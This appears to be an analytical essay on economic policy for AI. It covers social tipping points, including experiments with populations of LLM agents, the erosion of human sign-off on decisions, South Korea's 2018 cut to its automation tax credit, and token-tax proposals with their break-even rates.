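In a commentary on this experiment, *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) describes how conformity first opposes a change in incentives and then amplifies it. Initially, penalties push anyone who tries green back to blue, which is a balancing loop. Once enough people have moved, the same penalties fall on those who still choose blue, and each new convert adds to the pressure on the rest, so a reinforcing loop takes over. In Efferson's simulation, each person who still prefers blue has a one-in-ten chance per round of coming to prefer green. Behaviour hardly changes for about five rounds. In the sixth, the share of people choosing green starts to overtake the share who prefer it, and by the ninth everybody has switched.

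A payment can cause this reversal. In the baseline groups b was 14 percent of p, which gives the threshold of 43 percent. Doubling the gain to 28 percent of p would lower the threshold only to 36 percent, and the group would probably keep its convention. Raising the gain slightly more, to 32 percent of p, would lower the threshold to 34 percent, and the group would probably change. Most adjustments to the payment would therefore look like a waste of money, as Meadows would expect, but a small one at the right level would change the group's convention.

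### Committed minorities of AI agents

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming game with AI agents in place of people. Each agent was a copy of a language model that received a record of its last few encounters and picked a letter. The researchers did not tell the agents that they belonged to a group, but the groups, usually of 24, still settled on a shared letter. The researchers then added agents that always gave a different letter.

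The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2 70B (16 out of 24, a majority). Part of the variation came from preferences that appeared only during play, which testing one agent in isolation would not have revealed. Agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, for example, chose evenly between Q and M on their first move but favoured M by their third. Groups of these agents that started out agreed on Q drifted to M without any committed agents.

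Real agents are also unlikely to meet at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents using decision rules extracted from four language models. On a network where a few agents had many connections and most had few, the median critical minority was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions. It was 16 percent when they were scattered at random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected positions. At the extremes, some conventions collapsed with no committed agents, and others survived until at least 95 percent of the population was committed against them.

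The models in both studies date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones. Results differed so much between models of similar age that none of these percentages is a safe estimate for today's agents. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with AI agents a still unreliable way to study society. That is a good reason not to use them as stand-ins for people, but it matters less for studying how AI agents themselves behave.

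### When firms stop asking for a signature

Suppose lenders, hospitals and employers all expect a person to approve a loan refusal, a diagnosis or a dismissal. The convention survives partly because an organisation that dropped it alone would stand out. Its clients might leave and its insurer might charge more. But if most of its competitors had already dropped the convention, clients would be used to instant answers, and an organisation that still made them wait would stand out instead.

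Andreoni and colleagues' formula can illustrate what might happen to a convention of human sign-off, although none of the experiments involved one. If being the only firm without sign-off costs £100 per decision in lost business, and dropping sign-off saves £14 in staff time, the tipping threshold is 43 percent and the convention holds. If better AI raises the saving to £40, the threshold falls to 30 percent and firms will probably abandon the convention, even though nobody campaigned against it.

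A government could charge firms for each decision that no person has approved. A £5 charge would raise the threshold to 32.5 percent, still below the 35 percent line, and would probably only raise revenue. A £15 charge would raise it to 37.5 percent and might save the convention. If the government waited until sign-off had disappeared, firms that brought it back would face the penalty for being unusual. The charge would then have to exceed £70 to cover the £40 saving and a further £30 to overcome that penalty, whereas a little over £10 would have been enough earlier. These prices are invented, and the 35 percent line comes from students choosing colours. But more generally, restoring a convention would take a larger charge than preserving it, because conformity protects whichever practice is already common.

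Passaro and colleagues' result suggests that it also matters who moves first. A large bank or insurer deals with thousands of other firms, so its decision to stop asking for signatures, or to insist on them, could have more effect than the same decision by a hundred small lenders.

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on people. It used groups of 24, with AI agents making up from none to three quarters of the members. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape to each other and saw how similar their descriptions were. The agents had no instructions to promote anything. With 12.5 percent agents, the group agreed slightly more than an all-human group did, and mostly adopted the humans' way of describing the shape. With a third or a half, agreement was weaker. With 75 percent, it was strong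 again, but the people had moved towards the agents' way of describing it. Groups that followed the humans used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while groups that followed the agents listed triangles and squares.

People were at first less willing to adopt a description if they thought it came from an AI. That reluctance disappeared in the groups with 75 percent agents, although people there agreed less with the final description than people in the human-led groups. This is worrying for anyone who, like Jedlička, relies on people resisting AI, because people here stopped resisting without being persuaded. A convention can therefore disappear while most people still approve of it. Granovetter had noticed something similar in interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing.

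Chen and colleagues had only six people in each group with 75 percent agents, and choosing words for a shape is very different from giving up authority over a loan. They also used only one family of models. When they replaced the agents in the one-third groups with a smaller and weaker model, agreement rose back to about the human level and the agents had less influence over its content. One comparison can't establish a trend, but it gives no reason to expect more capable agents to have less influence.

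### Conviction, identity and hindsight

The obvious objection to these experiments is that participants don't care which name a stranger's face is given. Efferson makes a similar point about Sweden's switch to driving on the other side of the road. One morning in September 1967, the government stopped all traffic at 4:50, had drivers change sides, and let them continue at 5:00. The change lasted, but it was about as easy as a change of convention can be, because drivers only want to be on the same side as everyone else, and they all want this equally.

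Centola and colleagues accept that emotional attachment could make real conventions harder to shift. They tested a mild version of this in their model by making the old name worth up to twice as much as the new one, and a committed minority could still overturn the convention. That test covers only a preference that everybody shares, and Efferson warns that a society divided into camps may have no tipping point at all. If one group wears face masks and another defines itself by refusing them, persuading more of the first group may make the second more determined to refuse. The same could happen to human sign-off if it became a mark of supporting one political party. That might protect it among the party's supporters but lead others to reject it.

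People usually discover a tipping point by passing it. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite estimates that a minority of 30 to 40 percent is needed to change how women in corporate leadership are treated, and that as little as 0.3 percent is enough for some changes in language and society. A range this wide is little help to a legislator choosing a number. Granovetter admitted that personal thresholds are hard to measure before people act, and proposed estimating them from characteristics such as education and social position. A student, David Dozier, tried this with data on family planning in 23 Korean villages. His estimates predicted better than standard methods only when they explained more than half of the variation in when women had adopted family planning, and some of the characteristics could not have been measured beforehand.

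Andreoni and colleagues' success rate of 96 percent is much more impressive, but they set the payments and penalties themselves. Outside a laboratory, somebody would have to estimate what a hospital saves by removing a doctor's signature and what it would lose in reputation. They could look up the savings in the hospital's accounts, but the damage to its reputation is mostly guesswork until a hospital tries it.

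### Early-warning signals

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for signs that a system is approaching a threshold, such as slower recovery from small shocks. Granovetter's bell-curve crowd shows why this could work. If something briefly disturbs the number of rioters, the share of the disturbance that remains after each round equals the slope of F at the resting point, which plays the same part as the loop gain g. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is 10, about a fifth of the disturbance remains after one round, and nine tenths of it is gone within two. At 12, about 72 percent remains after one round, and it takes around seven rounds for nine tenths to disappear. Recovery has almost stopped by the time the standard deviation reaches its critical value.

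A regulator might watch how quickly lenders return to human sign-off after a disruption such as a scandal or a software failure. If some lenders suspend it during a staff shortage and all restore it within weeks, the convention is probably stable. It may be close to tipping if each lapse takes longer to reverse than the last.

The method fails when the push is sudden. Centola's confederates all began typing the new name at once, in groups whose convention had been stable, so there was no gradual approach to detect. An update to widely used software that removed the approval step by default could have the same effect. Slower recovery can also be a false alarm, because a system may drift towards a threshold and then away again. Measuring recovery speed also takes many similar shocks, but a country loses a particular convention only once. Andreoni and colleagues raise this last problem and propose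 testing warning signals in laboratory groups, which researchers can tip repeatedly.

Until somebody has done that, regulators would probably learn more from tracking the incentives than from counting how many firms still comply. In the groups that tipped, compliance stayed high while the reasons for it weakened, and then it collapsed. Regulators could detect some of that weakening by asking firms privately whether they would drop human approval if their competitors did. Publishing the answers would be riskier, since a public poll was enough to tip five of the six groups that held one.

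## South Korea's 2018 cut in its tax credit for automation

In January 2018 South Korea made robots slightly more expensive for medium-sized and large firms by cutting its tax credit for automation equipment by two percentage points. Since 2002 the credit had let firms subtract part of the equipment's price from their corporate tax bill. The government left the credit unchanged for small firms. Newspapers called the cut a robot tax. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) gives the credit rates as a share of the equipment's price.

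| Size of firm | Credit in 2017 | Credit from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 7% |
| Medium | 5% | 3% |
| Large | 3% | 1% |

Some other accounts get these figures wrong. For instance, the American think tank ITIF says the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, which is twice the real change.

The government that took office in May 2017 wanted to reduce inequality and withdrew several tax breaks from big companies, but it was not trying to slow automation. The automation credit was due to expire at the end of that year, and the government proposed extending it to the end of 2019 at lower rates, The Korea Times reported at the time. Firms of every size could therefore still get a tax credit for automating after the reform.

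### Why a smaller subsidy works like a tax

Under the old credit, a medium-sized firm paid 95 million won for a machine priced at 100 million. The cut raised that to 97 million, an increase of about 2 percent. Keeping the old credit and charging a tax of 2 million won on each machine would have raised the firm's cost by the same amount. Robots made in Korea cost around $22,000 on average at the time, so the cut came to roughly $440 per robot.

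Cutting a subsidy is easier than introducing a tax because it avoids an argument over how to define a robot. Korea already had a list of eligible equipment, and firms had a reason to declare what they bought to claim the credit, whereas a new tax would give them a reason to hide or relabel it. But the list went well beyond robots, covering automated warehouses, computers for designing products, and machinery for making semiconductors and high-strength fibres.

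The effect of a 2 percent price change depends on how many machines are close to breaking even. A firm might be considering four machines, each with a list price of 100, that would save it 80, 96, 110 and 150 over their working lives. If the credit lowers the price to 95, the firm buys the last three. If the credit is then cut and the price rises to 97, it no longer buys the machine that saves 96 but still buys the other two. The dropped machine is marginal automation, which barely pays for itself. The old credit was funding a wasteful purchase, because without a subsidy the firm would never have spent 100 to save 96.

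A small tax change therefore prevents many purchases if many machines are worth slightly more than they cost, and none if every machine is worth far more. Similarly, the riot in Granovetter's model depended on how many people had each threshold, and the average threshold predicted it poorly.

### The fall in robot installations

Braun studied the reform with Svea Holtmann, Jae Cho, Reinald Koch and Dominika Langenmayr. They first published the study as *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (2025) and revised it for Braun's doctoral thesis. Their robot data come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that collects figures from nearly all the major suppliers. The data give the number of robots each industry installed each year, and the study covers 2014 to 2021.

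The economists used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one, so that anything influencing both equally cancels out. They first compared Korean industries with the same industries in Japan, which is similarly rich and also uses many robots. The two countries had followed similar paths before 2018. After the reform, Korean robot installations fell relative to Japanese ones by about 30 percent in the chapter's detailed results, or 28 percent in its introduction.

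Within Korea, an industry installed 33 fewer robots a year, about 4 percent of the average before the reform, for each additional percentage point of its firms that lost part of the credit. Installations in the most exposed industries fell by around 76 percent relative to the least exposed.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. The margin of error around the 30 percent fall runs from about 3 to 50 percent, and an alternative statistical method gave a fall that could have been due to chance. A 30 percent fall would also mean that close to a third of the robots Korean firms had been buying stopped being worth buying when their subsidised price rose by about 2 percent. The share would have to be larger among the affected firms, because small firms kept their full credit. Yet *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (Kang, Lee and Quach, 2024) shows from tax returns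 that only about a quarter of large firms used the credit at all.

Firms sometimes respond strongly to small tax changes. Some countries offer bonus depreciation, which lets a firm immediately deduct a large part of a machine's cost from its taxable profit. Braun calculates that a 40 percent bonus is worth about 1.8 percent of the machine's price, close to the two points Korea removed. Eichfelder and colleagues (2023), whom Braun cites, found that abolishing such a bonus cut investment by 17 to 20 percent. A substantial fall in Korea is therefore plausible, though perhaps a smaller one than 30 percent.

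Factors other than the tax credit may also have reduced Korean robot purchases. According to IFR's *Korea hits new record*, electronics and car makers accounted for 82 percent of the country's demand for robots, and both bought fewer in 2018, when Korea was exposed to the trade dispute between the United States and China. The comparison with Japan removes shocks that affected an industry equally in both countries, but not one that hurt Korean electronics firms more than Japanese ones. Korean installations also started to fall in 2017, after the government had announced the cut but while firms could still claim the old rates. This is odd, because a firm that cared mainly about the credit should have hurried to buy its robots that year.

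Firms may have been reacting to the new government as much as to the cut itself. The government was also cutting credits for safety equipment and for large firms' research, and managers could reasonably have expected more cuts. Braun's team acknowledges that such reforms can change firms' expectations of future policy. To the extent that firms were reacting to the new government, investment fell because the government's goals had changed, and Meadows ranked a change of goals far above a change of parameter.

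### What company accounts show

The researchers also examined the accounts of about 2,500 Korean companies. They matched firms that lost part of the credit with firms that kept it and were similar in industry, age, assets, staff costs and past investment. Close matches were possible because the law did not count a company as small if it belonged to a large business group, so two firms of the same size could get different rates.

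After the reform, affected firms' investment in buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets fell by 2.6 to 2.8 percent of total assets relative to other firms. The average firm in the sample invested 6 percent of its assets a year, so this was a drop of nearly half. The lost credit was worth at most 2 percent of a firm's spending on automation, so the drop again looks too large for the cut to explain. When Braun's team kept only the firms with data on both investment and employment, the estimate shrank to 1.7 percent of assets and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

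The whole decline came from firms that the researchers classed as financially constrained, meaning that they probably had trouble raising money. These firms cut investment by 5.0 to 5.5 percent of assets, while unconstrained firms did not cut it. For a company that cannot borrow easily, a tax credit is also a source of cash, and losing it can stop a purchase that would still have been profitable. The researchers judged constraint by size and age, counting smaller and younger firms as more constrained, and found the same pattern when they used cash holdings instead.

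They concluded that unconstrained firms had moved money from robots into other equipment. This cannot be confirmed from the accounts, which do not list robots separately. Relative to the comparison group, these firms' sales rose by about 6 percent and their operating profit by about 19 percent, which the researchers take as a sign that the old credit had encouraged wasteful purchases. Some waste is likely, for the reason shown in the example of the four machines. But losing a 2 percent discount can hardly have raised profits by 19 percent, and it seems more likely that larger, older companies were doing well for other reasons.

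### Did firms hire people instead?

In the abstract of the 2025 version, Holtmann and colleagues wrote that affected firms increased employment. They were more cautious in the 2026 version, which found that employment in affected firms rose by an average of 2 percent relative to the others, too little to distinguish from zero. Only the unconstrained firms showed a clear gain, of about 4 percent. Their wage bills hardly rose, so the new jobs were probably low-paid. The estimated gain for constrained firms was 2 percent, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could easily have been the same in both groups.

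Kang, Lee and Quach found a similar pattern when they studied the same reform, focusing on firms with annual revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (roughly $40 million to $150 million). Employment in these firms rose by 3.8 percent and earnings per worker fell. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that some Korean firms hired people to do work that machines would otherwise have done, though not that the reform raised employment across the economy.

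Evidence from Japan appears to contradict this. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) studied a Japanese tax credit for productivity-enhancing equipment and found that eligible firms adopted more robots. The sales of firms that adopted robots grew, and one to three years later those firms employed significantly more people. If robots create jobs in the firms that buy them, discouraging robots should reduce employment.

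Studies of Korean firms disagree in the same way. According to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, a paper in a Bank of Korea journal found that firms with robots cut employment by about 2 percent compared with firms without them. Park and Shin (2025), in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity*, found that Korean firms employed more people after adopting robots, although at first they added only temporary jobs.

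Part of the disagreement probably comes from which firms buy robots. A firm that expects to grow may order robots and hire staff in the same year, without either causing the other. It may also take customers from competitors, who then lay people off, so employment rises at the firms with robots but not across the industry. Employment figures for only the firms with robots cannot rule this out.

The Korean and Japanese results could also both be right, because they concern different robots. A very productive robot lowers costs so much that the firm can sell more and needs extra people for the remaining work. A robot that barely pays for itself replaces a worker without lowering costs much, so sales hardly grow and few new jobs follow. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the second kind "so-so technologies". The Korean cut would mainly have stopped firms from buying these,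 whereas the Japanese employment figures cover firms that adopted robots of all kinds. Nobody has tested this explanation on the two reforms, but it is the best argument for a low tax on automation, which would discourage firms from buying the machines that help workers least without discouraging them from buying the most useful ones.

### Why economists recommended low robot taxes

Economists usually advise governments not to tax machines, because such a tax makes firms produce less than they could with the same resources. They recommend letting firms automate as they like and helping poorer people by taxing incomes and redistributing the money.

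The advice has an exception because tax offices can see what people earn but not why they earn it. Suppose robots lower the wages of assembly workers and raise those of engineers. The government would like to compensate only the assembly workers, but it has to give the same tax treatment to an engineer who earns the same amount by choosing to work few hours. Generous support for low earners therefore gives other people a reason to work less. A robot tax reduces this problem by keeping assembly workers' wages closer to engineers', so less redistribution through income tax is needed.

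*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) calculates the best robot tax in a model of the American economy where robots replace people in routine jobs and make everybody else more productive. Older routine workers cannot retrain, while young people choose their occupation knowing that robots are coming. The best tax starts at around 5 percent and falls to zero as the older workers retire. After that, a tax would only encourage young people to take jobs that robots do better.

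In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), Costinot and Werning relied on fewer assumptions about how the economy works. They argued that the tax should equal the harm that one more robot does by widening the gap between high and low wages, to the extent that income tax cannot efficiently offset it. Using estimates of how robots had affected Americans at different pay levels, they calculated a tax of 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. They also showed that the best rate can fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows, if each additional robot adds less to the wage gap than the one before.

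Korea's two-point cut is about as large as the small taxes that the theory recommends, but it left a subsidy in place. The credit went from a range of 3–7 percent to 1–7 percent. To follow the American estimates, the government would have had to abolish the credit and then add a tax.

Low rates make sense in these models because machines replace only some workers. The others gain from automation, and young people can join them. If AI could do nearly every job, young people would have no safe occupation to choose, and narrowing the gap between two groups of workers would do little good when both were losing their wages to the owners of machines. Guerreiro and colleagues' tax disappears because the last generation of stranded workers eventually retires. If AI kept automating new occupations, every decade would bring newly stranded workers, and a tax might remain justified indefinitely. But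 if wages stopped being most people's main income, taxing profits or the owners of capital might work better than taxing each machine.

In the models, people's welfare also depends only on how much they consume and how much they work. The models leave out the value of being able to strike, and of a government needing its citizens' labour and taxes. A rate of 1 to 5 percent therefore concerns how to share income, and someone worried about gradual disempowerment could accept the models and still want a higher tax.

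### Korea's robots after the cut

Korean factories installed 37,807 robots in 2018. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, they have installed around 31,000 a year since 2019, and 30,000 in 2025. World installations grew by 11 percent in 2025, so Korea's flat figures are unusual. The smaller tax credit may have contributed, but Korea already used more robots per worker than any other country and may have been running out of good places to put them.

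The total number of robots kept growing because firms still added more than they scrapped. Korea had about 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2021, and 1,012 in 2023 according to ITIF's *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026). In November 2026, Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* reported a new figure of 1,066, still the highest in the world and more than twice Japan's 452. These figures are only a rough guide to the trend, since EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* also cites the IFR but gives 1,220.

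In Meadows' bathtub analogy, the reform slightly reduced the inflow. If a robot lasts 12 years, a fall in installations from 37,800 to 31,000 a year reduces the number of robots a country eventually has from about 450,000 to about 370,000. So even if the smaller credit caused the entire decline, which is unlikely, Korea would end up with about a fifth fewer robots than otherwise, but still more than the 300,000 it had in 2018.

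Fear of losing ground to other countries put pressure on the reform. ITIF argues that slow automation does not save a country's jobs in the long run, because firms build their next factories elsewhere. By 2024 the section of the tax law that had contained the automation credit held a broader investment credit, with special rates for technologies that the government considers strategic. KPMG's *Korea Tax Brief* (2024) describes a proposal to extend those rates to the end of 2027 to keep these industries competitive. Ordinary firms seem to have gained less from the credit. *Don't tax the robot*, a column in The Korea Times in September 2025, still called for a more generous credit for them and opposed new proposals to tax robots and AI use.

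The Korean cut was small, but it probably still stopped some purchases, because some machines were worth buying only with the full credit. Machines that saved far more than they cost were still good investments at 97 percent of the list price, and would have been even at 105 percent. A tax of a few percent on AI would likewise have little effect wherever AI does a job for a small fraction of a person's wage.

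## Taxes on AI use and the size of AI's cost advantage

When recent proposals to tax AI use specify a rate, it is usually between 2 and 10 percent. In May 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models. (Tokens are the small pieces of text or data that a model processes, and companies bill customers by the token.) Amodei's later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives no rate, but mentions taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains as ways to pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work.

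In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, DuckDuckGo founder Gabriel Weinberg proposes a 10 percent surcharge on token charges, which he notes roughly matches the payroll taxes employers pay. He would hold the money in a protected fund until it is clearer what displaced workers need. A House bill of August 2026 would start at 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever raises more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The same month, Bill Gates published an essay calling for taxes on tokens and robots (quoted in Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*). Gates expects such a tax to "slow the rush away from human labor a little" and to raise money for retraining and welfare.

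### Whether businesses would pay

Several economists who favour a tax on AI mainly want the revenue, and would exempt the businesses whose use of AI displaces workers. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish a household that pays for a chatbot as a final service, which the government can tax like a streaming subscription, from a manufacturer that uses the same chatbot as productive capital, for example to plan deliveries. If every firm in a supply chain paid tax on its AI and passed the cost on, the tax would accumulate in the price of the finished product and discourage useful investment.

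Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax AI services only when consumers buy them, and they oppose taxes on robots and computing equipment for now. If AI systems came to run companies by themselves and reinvested nearly everything they earned, there would be little consumption or labour income left to tax, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the systems' accumulation of resources directly. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

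The most detailed design is in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), by the Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez. In their example the rate is 10 percent, so an AI company would owe 10 cents on a dollar's worth of tokens. They copy Korinek and Lockwood's exemption for business use and also exempt small AI companies. They describe the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which they define as a tax meant to remove the incentive to replace people with machines. Their version could not do that, because business use is exempt. The tax would apply to a student using a chatbot for homework but not to an insurer that replaced its claims staff with AI.

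By contrast, the token tax that Tom Steyer proposed while running for governor of California would apply to large-scale corporate use and spare consumers, his campaign told Bloomberg Government (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, 2026). Only a tax that covers business use can change an employer's choice between a person and AI.

### Counting tokens and robots

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that anyone can define what these taxes would apply to. Speaking to Bloomberg Government, he asked what counts as one robot, and how to identify one token when software can divide and rearrange data endlessly. Different models split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A fixed charge per token would therefore cost speakers of some languages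 more, and a company could reduce its tax bill by making each token longer.

Taxing a percentage of the customer's bill largely avoids the problem, because the tax office needs only the invoice. Greg Casar, one of the House bill's sponsors, said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax* that taxing the higher of tokens and revenue would stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. But a company that runs a freely available model on its own computers gets no invoice. Irwin and colleagues call this a core problem and suggest that governments keep an international register of advanced chips.

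For models that companies sell, Irwin and colleagues want cloud providers, which rent out the computers that models run on, to check the figures in up to three stages.

1. The cloud provider compares the number of tokens the AI company reports with its own records.
2. If that fails, the company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, a method borrowed from Norway.
3. If that fails too, outside auditors inspect how the model generated its output.

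Nobody has made either of the first two stages work reliably. A company might hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning, or secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it claims to be running. For now the tax would depend on the third stage, which companies would resist to protect trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues nevertheless rate the tax as highly auditable. Their scheme is weakest at a company like Google, which owns both the models and the cloud and so would be checking itself.

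### The break-even tax rate

Suppose a task costs an employer w with a person and c with AI. A tax at rate t raises the cost of AI to c × (1 + t), so the person becomes cheaper when

t > w/c − 1

| Cost with a person | Cost with AI | Break-even tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $95 | about 5% |
| $100 | $50 | 100% |
| $100 | $5 | 1,900% |

If a worker costs $100 for a task, a 10 percent tax on AI changes the employer's choice only if AI costs between $91 and $100 before the tax. As with South Korea's smaller tax credit, its effect depends on how many tasks are in that narrow range.

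In most studies of actual costs, AI is far cheaper than human labour. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same tasks in a range of occupations. People charged $24.79 a task on average, while agents running on the language models GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39 respectively. These savings depend on the agents' work being good enough to use.

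A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, used data from METR, which measures what AI systems can do. It examined tasks long enough that each model succeeds about half the time. When recent models succeeded, they cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would, and this share had not risen as models took on longer tasks. At 3 percent, the break-even tax is about 3,200 percent.

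The cost of gas power in Britain gradually approached that of coal, until a modest tax could make gas the cheaper of the two. On METR's tasks, however, AI mostly goes from being unable to do the work to doing it for a few percent of what a person would cost, so there is hardly any period in which a 10 percent tax could change whether a person or AI does it.

The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure that AI will stay cheap. The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown quickly, but so have the size of models and the number of tokens they use. If costs grow faster than task length, AI becomes less competitive with people. According to the LessWrong post, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64 because it divides the budget needed for very long tasks by the length of much shorter ones. Even if AI cost $59 an hour, the highest figure the post derives from that method, protecting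 somebody paid $150 an hour would require a tax of about 150 percent. A weakness of the post is that models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap.

### What AI costs once somebody checks it

Employers also have to pay people to check AI's work and redo it when it is bad. The best figures on this come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), in which professionals in 44 occupations wrote realistic tasks and other experts compared AI and human work without knowing which was which. On 220 of these tasks, a person took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at typical wages. OpenAI's GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper, which implies a cost of about 76 cents. But an expert needed 109 minutes to check GPT-5's work, at a cost of $86, and preferred it to the human version only 39 percent of the time.

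If p is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, r the cost of checking it and m the AI bill, and a person redoes every failure from scratch, then

cost with AI = m + r + (1 − p) × w

For GPT-5 this comes to 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307. The saving has shrunk from more than 99 percent to 15 percent, which looks like something a moderate tax could wipe out. However, a token tax applies only to m, the 76 cents. The break-even rate becomes

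t = (p × w − r)/m − 1

or about 7,100 percent. Letting the model try repeatedly before a person takes over increases the saving but leaves this rate unchanged, because each attempt pays for itself under the same condition.

Some models failed the test even without a tax. GPT-4o was over 5,000 times cheaper than a person before counting the cost of checking its work, but that work was good enough only 12.5 percent of the time. Using it would have raised the average cost of a task to about $402. In this calculation, AI starts to save money once it succeeds about 24 percent of the time. A 10 percent tax on GPT-5's bill would raise the required success rate from 24.03 to 24.05 percent. Whether AI saves money therefore depends on its success rate and the cost of checking, and the price of tokens has almost no influence.

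OpenAI sells these models and so has an interest in showing savings, but some of its assumptions make the savings look smaller. It treated AI work as unusable whenever it lost to a human expert's, although reviewers most often rated GPT-5's failures as acceptable but weaker. It also left out the cost of checking human work. On the other hand, it did not count the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of GPT-5's failures. Brand and Burnham (2026) caution in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could take over whole jobs.

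GPT-5 is also well behind current models. A stronger model would succeed more often but might use more tokens. If it succeeded 80 percent of the time and cost $20 a task, with the same checking, the break-even tax would still be about 900 percent.

As success rates rise, checking AI's work becomes the largest remaining expense, and employers save far more by skipping it than they would pay under any plausible token tax. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking will limit automation because expert time stays scarce while computing becomes abundant, and that firms will be tempted to use AI without proper oversight. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which small changes in ability can abruptly shift a worker from doing a task, to delegating it to AI and checking the result, to delegating without checking. A token tax would do little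 to preserve human sign-off, because employers would pay the same tax whether or not anyone reads the output.

### Where AI is close to break-even

AI can also cost more than human labour on hard problems. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) tested six AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR spent more than $10,000 running the agents, and estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The older models made no real progress. The newer ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, outperformed people at first but soon stopped producing new ideas. People would have achieved more for the same money at budgets above $3,000, and possibly at lower ones.

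A small tax on tokens would probably make little difference, even at the point where people and AI agents are equal and the break-even tax is zero. Computing for experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so a 10 percent tax on tokens would have added at most 3 percent to the total cost of those runs. METR also found that modest changes in the cost of the agents' work would barely change the budget at which people overtake them. The estimate of human costs is rough because it relies mainly on interviews with two contributors. METR did not test people working with AI.

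Companies do care about their AI bills. In spring 2026 some were tracking employees' token use as a sign of innovation, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". *Tokenmaxxing is dead* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by late May they were abandoning it because the returns were disappointing. These uses may well have been near break-even, but without AI the work often would not have been done at all. A tax that discouraged them would therefore have saved money and electricity but not many jobs.

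### How much time a tax could buy

Amodei hopes that policy can slow job losses and give society time to adapt, though he puts more faith in incentives to keep workers than in taxes on AI. A token tax could buy time by postponing the day when AI becomes cheaper than a person. If AI prices fall by a factor of k each year, the delay in years is

ln(1 + t)/ln(k)

| Tax rate | Delay if prices halve each year | Delay if prices fall tenfold each year |
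|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16 days | 5 days |
| 10% | 50 days | 15 days |
| 100% | 1 year | 110 days |
| 1,900% | 4.3 years | 1.3 years |

These rates of decline are illustrative. METR (2026) notes that researchers usually measure the trend by the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. That cost can fall while bills rise. In OpenAI's test, GPT-4o cost about 7 cents a task and the newer GPT-5 about 76 cents, because customers who want better results pay for a model that does more work. The table therefore applies to tasks that AI can already do well and where price is the only thing stopping employers from using it.

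A fixed charge per token would behave differently, because it becomes larger relative to the price as the price falls. Steyer proposed "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but never said what fraction. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, or 0.0015 cents each. If the unit were a token, a tax of a ten-thousandth of a cent would have added only about 7 percent to that price. A tax of a tenth of a cent would have added more than 6,000 percent, which exceeds most of the break-even rates above. If prices then halved, the tax as a percentage of the price would double without a new vote.

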